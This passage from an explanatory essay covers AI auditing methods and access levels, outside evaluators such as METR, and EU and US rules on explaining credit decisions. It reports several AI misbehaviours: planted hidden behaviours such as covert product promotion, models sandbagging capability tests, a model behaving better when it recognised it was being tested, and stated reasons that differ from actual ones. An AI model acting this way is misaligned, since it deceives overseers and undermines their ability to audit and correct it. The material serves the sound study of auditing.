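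A crosscoder is like an SAE but learns latents for two models at once. It got nine of 15 right, which is a weak result because random guessing would get at least nine right about 30% of the time. Integrated gradients got 11 right, which guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time. They may have been useful, but the test is too small to show that they beat the crosscoder. The team chose the model whose attributions had the higher average error and variance. Nobody had to notice a triangle on a map, so the attributions weren't used to explain anything. A test based on saliency maps got only eight of 15 right.

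The most successful method used gradients to change each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. It was good at identifying the faulty model, especially once the team knew to look at trucks, so an auditor would know which model to reject. But it could not reconstruct the triangle that triggered the fault.

The researchers then moved to small language models, where both attribution and crosscoders did poorly. One model secretly promoted Tide detergent. Gradient attribution was noisy and the crosscoder's latents were too noisy to use, but when the team asked about laundry, the model invented companies with Tide-themed names. Another model gave false hope about incurable diseases. After a hint, the team asked it for stories about people with cancer, and the stories tended to end happily, but the team did not identify the fault. The team needed a very strong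 hint to discover that a third model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter.

In one case, prompting without a hint revealed secret instructions that the first team had placed in the model's system message. But the later conference version, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, concludes that effective methods for auditing language models needed some hints about the fault. This resembles the earlier finding that attribution maps are better at confirming a suspicion than raising one.

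*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a different test, in which auditors fine-tune 3–25% of a model's parameters on the behaviour they suspect. The behaviour then becomes more noticeable in a model that already had it than in one that didn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, Qwen3-14B. It stops working if auditors fine-tune too many parameters, perhaps because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch. The researchers also applied it to hidden behaviours that nobody had planted, which most of these contests do not include.

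### Which tool to try first

AuditBench supports starting with a large batch of varied prompts when an auditor can't see the training data and doesn't suspect a particular behaviour. Internal tools are worth trying next if the prompts reveal nothing, or if the auditor has found a strange behaviour and wants to know its cause. An auditor who has the training data should also search it early, because a simple search can be quick. An auditor who has access to an earlier version of the model can compare the two versions.

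None of these contests shows whether feature attribution or circuit tracing is better at finding hidden behaviour. AuditBench compares prompting with internal tools, but it doesn't include feature attribution or circuit tracing. Its SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations without changing them, so on their own they provide clues but not mechanistic explanations.

The approaches could also rank differently on natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. Their main results come from a single base model. They also expect that more capable agents may need less help to use tools well.

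Sometimes none of the available tools works reliably. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes an audit of five models, some of which deliberately did badly on capability tests. Using prompts and deception probes, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. When they could also fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly.

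## What can an outside auditor check?

In these contests, the organisers decided what the auditors could see. With a commercial model, the developer usually decides, and it could lose customers or face legal action if the auditors find a serious problem.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compared the tests that different kinds of access allow in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Grey-box access, which they place between black-box and white-box access, reveals a few internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any analysis they like but the weights never leave the developer's servers.

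| Access | What the auditor can explain alone | What only the developer can supply | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Which inputs matter, using LIME, Kernel SHAP or counterfactuals | Gradient attributions, latents, circuits, training data | Behaviour that no tested input brings out, and the cause of any fault |
| White-box, full or de facto | Also which internal parts matter, using gradients, probes, ablation, patching or steering | Training data and the reasons for design decisions | Where a fault came from, and mechanisms that the auditor's tools miss |
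| Outside-the-box only | What the data and training process could have taught the model | Any explanation of a particular output | Whether the model learned it, and faults with no obvious source in the data |

An auditor can find some failures without the weights. In the pneumonia case, black-box access would be enough to show that adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk. But without outside-the-box information about how the hospital had treated those patients, the auditor might think the low score was correct. Ablating parts of the network would show how it computed the score, but not why the score was dangerous.

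Black-box access also varies. In an ordinary chat window, auditors can't write the first words of the model's answer or have the model continue a text outside the chat format, two of the techniques that worked best in AuditBench. They usually can't see token probabilities either, so they would have to sample the model's answer about 400 times to estimate a probability to within about five percentage points. Measuring the effect of removing each token from a 2,000-token prompt would then take about 800,000 runs instead of 2,000.

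Even with generous black-box access, auditors can't study a model separately from the filters on its inputs and outputs, as Casper and colleagues point out. If a service refuses a dangerous request, a filter may have blocked it, and the model might comply without the filter. Developers who know the test questions can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets auditors search for failures with gradients, which was the most successful approach in the contest with image classifiers. It also lets them fine-tune a model to see whether dangerous abilities return. Casper and colleagues argue that it can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users by echoing their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model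 probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The logic is sound, but few models would pass this test, because a model that follows a conversation will normally represent what users say about themselves, and failing the test would not show that the model flatters anyone.

Training data was decisive in Anthropic's auditing game, and it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related content others had overlooked. A developer's own test results also help, because auditors can concentrate on what those tests left out.

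### When the provider and the auditor want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan chooses the explanation and wants its decision to stand, while the applicant, or an auditor acting for them, may want to challenge it.

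A developer can often choose among many explanations of the same decision. For a model trained on German Credit, a dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. The explanations also depend on which model the developer chooses. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A developer could defend either model on its accuracy, so an auditor would struggle to object to the explanations that came with it. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou warn in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that providers can use this freedom to hide a model's bias.

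Auditors can't judge an explanation by its appearance. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP values from a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

An auditor therefore has to check a supplied explanation against the model, which requires at least being able to query it. But an auditor who can query the model can also test it for faults directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on records the auditor has chosen. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanation is then useless. They reach much the same conclusion for an auditor who has the source code and training data. That auditor could confirm that the bank had run the explanation software properly, but could not show that one of many plausible explanations was the right one.

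### When a supplied explanation still helps

This conclusion applies better to loan models, which Bordt and colleagues had in mind, than to language models. An auditor can run thousands of records through a loan model and compare the results. There are far too many possible prompts to test a language model this way, so a developer's explanation can help by suggesting which ones to try.

A developer's explanation can also save an auditor work on a simpler model. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs of inputs, and an explanation that identifies one pair gives the auditor somewhere to start. If the suggestion is wrong, the auditor has wasted only a few queries. Testing only that pair is risky, though, because the developer has a reason to steer the auditor away from the worst fault.

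Some explanations commit the provider to a claim that could turn out false. If a bank says that an applicant would have got the loan with €5,000 more income, an auditor can test this by querying the model once with the higher income. If the claim is false, the auditor learns something about the bank as well as the model. An attribution of 0.3 to income is much harder to disprove, unless the bank also states the method, its settings and the background data. An auditor can specify these in advance, which removes much of the bank's choice over how the attribution is calculated.

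An explanation is more believable when it counts against whoever supplied it. A bank has little reason to falsely admit that an applicant's postcode lowered their score. But if the bank's explanation doesn't mention the postcode, the auditor has learned very little about whether it affected the score.

### Borrowed latents, labels and prompts

Mechanistic evidence is less ambiguous in that other people can repeat the experiment. If a developer claims that ablating a certain SAE latent stops the model from lying in response to a given prompt, anyone with white-box access and the same SAE can run the ablation and check. But the developer still chooses the SAE, the labels and the prompts, and an auditor who receives only the results depends on those choices.

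Suppose a latent for deception is active in 2% of a model's conversations. A developer could easily show an auditor 150 conversations in which it is inactive. A random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one in which it is active. The auditor should therefore draw the sample, ideally from real use.

The label may also be wrong. A latent labelled "deception" might respond to stories about liars but not to the model's own lies. An auditor who can read the latent's activity can check this by giving the model examples of both.

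An auditor can't use the developer's SAE to find a concept that the SAE failed to learn. Finding one requires the model's original activations. Training a second SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, but training a probe takes little, and a probe can independently check for any fault that the auditor can illustrate with examples.

These checks matter most for claims that behavioural tests can't settle, such as Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better partly because it recognised when it was being tested. Ordinary users can't repeat the experiment behind that finding because they can't read or change the model's activations.

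### Is the audited model the one in use?

An auditor also has to know which model it is examining. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied several of Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's report uses codenames that Anthropic supplied, such as "Model 2" and "Model 3", and METR understands that the company uses different names internally. An auditor who vouches for a product has to connect the results to the model that customers use, though this may not matter in a study of how quickly a company's models are improving.

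Even a small change to a model after the audit could matter. OpenAI's researchers repaired a misaligned model with a short round of fine-tuning, and a similarly short round might introduce a fault. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the audited weights, a short code that would almost certainly be different if any weight changed. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that a file contains the audited weights, but not that the company's servers are running that file.

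The auditor could also record the audited model's token probabilities on some secret prompts and later compare them with those of the public service. A close match would be good evidence that the public service runs the audited model, but not proof, because a later change might affect only prompts outside the sample.

### Repeating a finding without releasing the weights

A second auditor who wants to repeat a mechanistic finding needs the same model version, SAE, prompts, intervention strengths and rules for grading the answers. A developer can share most of this without releasing the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze the model itself through an interface to the developer's servers. In one version, auditors develop their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model.

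Keeping the weights on a server does not guarantee that they stay secret. Casper and colleagues warn that auditors might be able to reconstruct them from other information. For example, if an interface shows that the input to a unit is 2, and that multiplying it by the unit's weight gives 6, the weight must be 3. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, if the interface shows these results for every unit, about 10,000 suitably varied examples are enough to solve for all the layer's weights.

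An auditor who wants to train a transcoder needs the inputs and outputs of part of the model on a large body of text. The interface could let auditors train the transcoder on the server and download only the results. Casper and colleagues expect disagreements over what is safe to share, and recommend a process for developers to object to specific requests and for someone to settle the dispute.

Auditors could instead work in the developer's offices, where they could use the model more freely. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

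### Security and trade secrets

Stolen weights would let someone use a model without its filters and train away its safeguards. This is a good reason not to give auditors copies, but a weaker reason to refuse them access on site or through a well-designed interface. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Financial auditors also see valuable secrets, and contracts and conflict-of-interest rules limit how they can use this information.

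Trade secrets are a harder problem because a company may most want to protect the very information an auditor needs to judge a risk. The Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, says Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Redactions can make an auditor's findings harder for readers to check, as METR's report of 5 November 2026 shows. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted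 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

McCandlish's argument is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a second auditor bound by the same rules. If another organisation saw the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, readers would depend less on METR.

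An auditor with private access can also find that a public account is misleading when nobody could tell from that account alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic had issued in August and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

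### What access auditors have in late 2026

The European Union has the clearest legal power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a provider complies with the Act when the provider's documents are not enough. It can request access through programming interfaces or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. The article does not mention activations or interventions, so an examiner who wanted to test a mechanistic explanation would have to argue that these count as appropriate technical means.

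Transparency rules can give auditors more documents without letting them test the model. Anthropic backed transparency bills including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such measures were no longer enough. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as regulators inspect aircraft before they enter service.

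The commitments that followed in September were voluntary. Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, and several companies signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access".

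According to CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. However, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, needs approval to publish.

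METR still has no access to customer data, so it can't draw its own random sample of real conversations. It also can't see the model's architecture, which would make it hard to trace a circuit independently. It might be able to use Anthropic's interpretability tools, but it would then depend on Anthropic's SAEs and labels.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR if it upsets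 Anthropic.

Outside auditors depend on staff who feel free to answer their questions, since an employee may know about a fault that no document mentions. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed this.

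METR's earlier reviews show what outsiders have been able to check. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the complete sabotage report, judged the redactions against four criteria, and tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used evidence that included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

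Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. METR (2026) says the companies could decide which nonpublic evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over its report.

This kind of access helps METR judge whether a developer's conclusions follow from its evidence. But written reasoning is output, so an auditor could not test a developer's claim about a latent by reading it.

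## What can a person affected by a decision learn and contest?

A person affected by an automated decision may want to understand it, get a different result next time, or show that it was wrong or unlawful. An explanation can help with one of these aims but not the others. The person also has less access than an auditor and usually sees only the decision in their own case.

### One refusal, two true explanations

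Suppose a lender approves a loan if

2 · income + tenure − 3 · defaults ≥ 10

Here income is in tens of thousands of euros a year, tenure is years in the current job, and defaults is the number of loans the applicant has failed to repay. An applicant with an income of 3, a tenure of 2 and no defaults scores 6 + 2 = 8, so the lender refuses.

The lender could truthfully say that an income of 4 would have been enough, since 8 + 2 = 10, or that a tenure of 4 would have been enough, since 6 + 4 = 10. The lender chooses which counterfactual to give, and its interests may conflict with the applicant's.

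The choice of counterfactual affects what the applicant does next. An applicant told about tenure can wait two years and hope that the lender keeps the same rule, while one told about income may look for a better-paid job. But moving to a job that pays €40,000 resets their tenure to 0, so they score 8 again and the lender still refuses. They would need €50,000, which the counterfactual did not show.

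The choice also affects whether the applicant can find a mistake. Suppose the lender's records are wrong and the applicant has been in the job for four years. If the lender mentions tenure, the applicant will probably spot the error. If it mentions only income, they may never learn that correcting the record would get them the loan.

Neither counterfactual shows whether the rule is justified, because both would be true even if the lender had made up the numbers. The applicant does not learn whether tenure predicts repayment or why the threshold is 10.

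With real credit data, a lender can have many counterfactual explanations to choose from. Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian dataset with 14 fields. Two algorithms each changed a single, different field, another changed all 14, and one found no counterfactual. Some algorithms also give different results each time they run, so a lender could rerun them until it got an explanation it liked.

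### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only in certain cases, for example when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

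These rights can apply to a company that only calculates a score. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

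The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which had to show her which of her data the company had used. She was entitled to this however complex the system was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

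In the lending example, a good answer might say that the applicant got six points for income and two for tenure, would have lost three for each default, and needed ten. It could add that another €10,000 of income or another two years in the job would have been enough. That would probably meet the Court's standard. An answer that mentioned only income probably would not, because the applicant could not tell that the lender had also used tenure and defaults.

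The words "actually applied" also matter because an explanation can sound sensible without giving the reasons that determined the result. This could happen if a lender asked a language model to write the refusal letter, since experiments have shown that the reasons models state are not always the ones that determined their answers. It could also happen if the lender used a LIME explanation that fits its model poorly.

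The customer also needed a way to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With the list, she could have checked whether the company had treated her consistently.

The ruling does not guarantee she will see such a list. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. But the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would put a trade secret at risk.

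These rights could still change. In August, Kowalski (*AI Act*, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

### The new right in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It lets affected people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

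The organisation using the system, here the lender, has to provide the explanation. It would have to say, for instance, whether an employee reviewed the score of 8 and whether that employee could have approved the loan anyway. Feature attributions and counterfactuals can help identify the main elements of the decision, but analysing the model alone could not show what part the employee played.

On paper, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, the original start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. But the official text on EUR-Lex postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not change.

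It may have little practical effect yet. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in the part of the Act postponed until 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that its system is not legally high-risk before then.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could keep an existing loan model outside Article 86 even after December 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A court may have to settle how these provisions interact, so for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

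### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse-action notice stating either the specific principal reasons or how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

Ranking feature attributions is a natural way to choose the principal reasons for a refusal, but the ranking depends on the baseline. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 3.5 and a tenure of 5, while the average approved applicant has an income of 5.5 and the same tenure. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant loses one point for income and three for tenure, so tenure ranks first. Compared with the average approved applicant, the loss is five points for income and three for tenure, so income ranks first. Neither ranking shows how much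 either input would have to change for approval.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately describe the decision.

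The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the first circular in May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second among the documents withdrawn. The withdrawals did not themselves change Regulation B, so a lender must still give specific reasons, but an applicant can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current position.

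| Law | What the person can ask for | What kind of explanation fits | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | How the organisation actually used their data | The data used, and which changes would have altered the result | Whether the rule is justified |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | A description of the whole procedure, including the main factors | What would have changed the result |
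| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | A short list based on a faithful attribution | How large a change they would need |

### Do explanations improve judgement or only trust?

An explanation can comply with the law without helping anyone judge the decision. Researchers have to test explanations on people to find out whether they help, and few do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% included user studies. The model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a small sample, so the figure is approximate. User studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which the researchers did not count.

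About 59% of the researchers and practitioners surveyed in the same paper said that enhancing trust was one of their goals, but only about 12% had run user studies. Trust is a poor goal by itself, because an explanation that makes people trust a faulty model does harm.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Seeing a simple model's weights helped participants predict its estimates, but did not help them decide when to follow it. It also made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to deal with.

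In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw just the system's confidence.

In both studies, people were using a model's advice, not disputing a decision about themselves. A refused applicant has more reason to be sceptical, so these results may overstate how easily an explanation would persuade them. But an applicant who finds "income of 4" reasonable may see no need to ask about tenure. A more relevant study would plant errors in some applicants' records, give them different kinds of explanation, and count how many noticed the errors and challenged the decision successfully, rather than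 ask how satisfied they were.

Goethals and colleagues cite work by Bove and colleagues suggesting that loan applicants can benefit from receiving several explanations rather than one. In the lending example, giving the applicant both counterfactuals would let them choose what to change and prompt them to check both records.

### Why a circuit diagram rarely helps

The lender's formula fully describes how its model works, and a refused applicant could follow it, but it would not show whether the lender was right to count tenure. A circuit diagram of a large neural network is usually less complete than this formula and much harder to read.

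The applicant would need access to the model's internals and the expertise to experiment on them to check such a diagram. A lender that sent one as its explanation would probably also fail the Court's test, since the Court ruled out describing every step in detail to someone who needs a short, clear answer.

A circuit also covers only part of the decision. It might show how the model produced the score of 8, but not why the lender's managers chose a threshold of 10. They might have raised it from 8 the previous week because the lender was short of funds. The same circuit would then have led to an approval before the change.

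Mechanistic evidence could still help indirectly, through an expert working for a court or regulator. Suppose a lender's neural network scores applicants from their bank transactions, and an applicant suspects that it detects illness and lowers the score for it. The lender says that only income and job history mattered. An expert could first delete payments to pharmacies and see whether the score rises, which requires only black-box access. But the network might also detect illness from hospital parking fees or gaps in salary, so deleting only the pharmacy payments might change little.

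With access to the activations, the expert could train a probe to find a direction that represents illness, then ablate that direction. If the score rises, and ablating random directions does not raise it similarly, the expert has evidence that the lender's explanation left something out. The expert would still have to check that the direction represents illness and not, for example, low income. The applicant could use a sentence or two stating the conclusion to challenge the refusal, without needing to see the experiments.

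Some authorities can obtain the access this requires. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent experts to help it and order companies to provide access to certain AI systems. The AI Office can use its powers after an affected person complains. But it mainly supervises systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, so many ordinary loan models would fall outside its remit.

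### Why discrimination shows up across people

Suppose 100 disabled and 100 non-disabled people apply to the lender, all with an income of 3.5 and no defaults. Each gets 7 points for income and so needs a tenure of at least 3. Eighty of the non-disabled applicants have enough tenure, but only 50 of the disabled applicants do, because some have changed or left jobs for health reasons.

The lender approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other, but every refused applicant in either group can truthfully be told that a tenure of 3 would have been enough. The model has no input for disability, so no counterfactual could include it, and the difference in approval rates appears only when someone compares the two groups.

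A single applicant could not easily make this comparison. If they found ten applicants from each group, they might see eight approvals in one and five in the other, which could easily happen by chance. With 100 in each group, the same gap in approval rates would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

The gap would not settle whether the rule is unlawful. The lender might argue that people with longer tenure are more likely to repay. To test this, someone would need past borrowers' repayment records and would have to check whether another rule could predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. Neither an explanation of one refusal nor a circuit contains that evidence.

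An individual explanation can sometimes expose more direct discrimination. If a model uses sex as an input, and changing only that input turns a refusal into an approval, this counterfactual is strong evidence that sex affected the decision. But a lender has little reason to disclose it. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, lets users choose which inputs an explanation may mention. If the lender leaves sex off the list, the explanations won't show that it affected the decision.

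Group comparisons also require data that a lender may not have, such as health or ethnicity, which are among the special categories of data that EU law protects most strictly. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers widened an exception for detecting and correcting bias because risk-scoring tools can effectively shut some groups out of public services. The new Article 4a allows organisations that use AI systems to process such data for this purpose when strictly necessary, but does not require them to.

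The safeguards in Article 4a also prohibit passing the data to anyone else. The lender could use this exception to compare approval rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants, but not to send the underlying health data to a refused applicant's expert. It could still disclose the approval rates, which need not identify anyone.

Public bodies that enforce equality law may be able to help. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act lets them request, through the authority that supervises the AI system, documents that companies have created or kept under the Act. They can then look beyond one person's refusal, but the documents will show a gap between groups only if someone has measured it.
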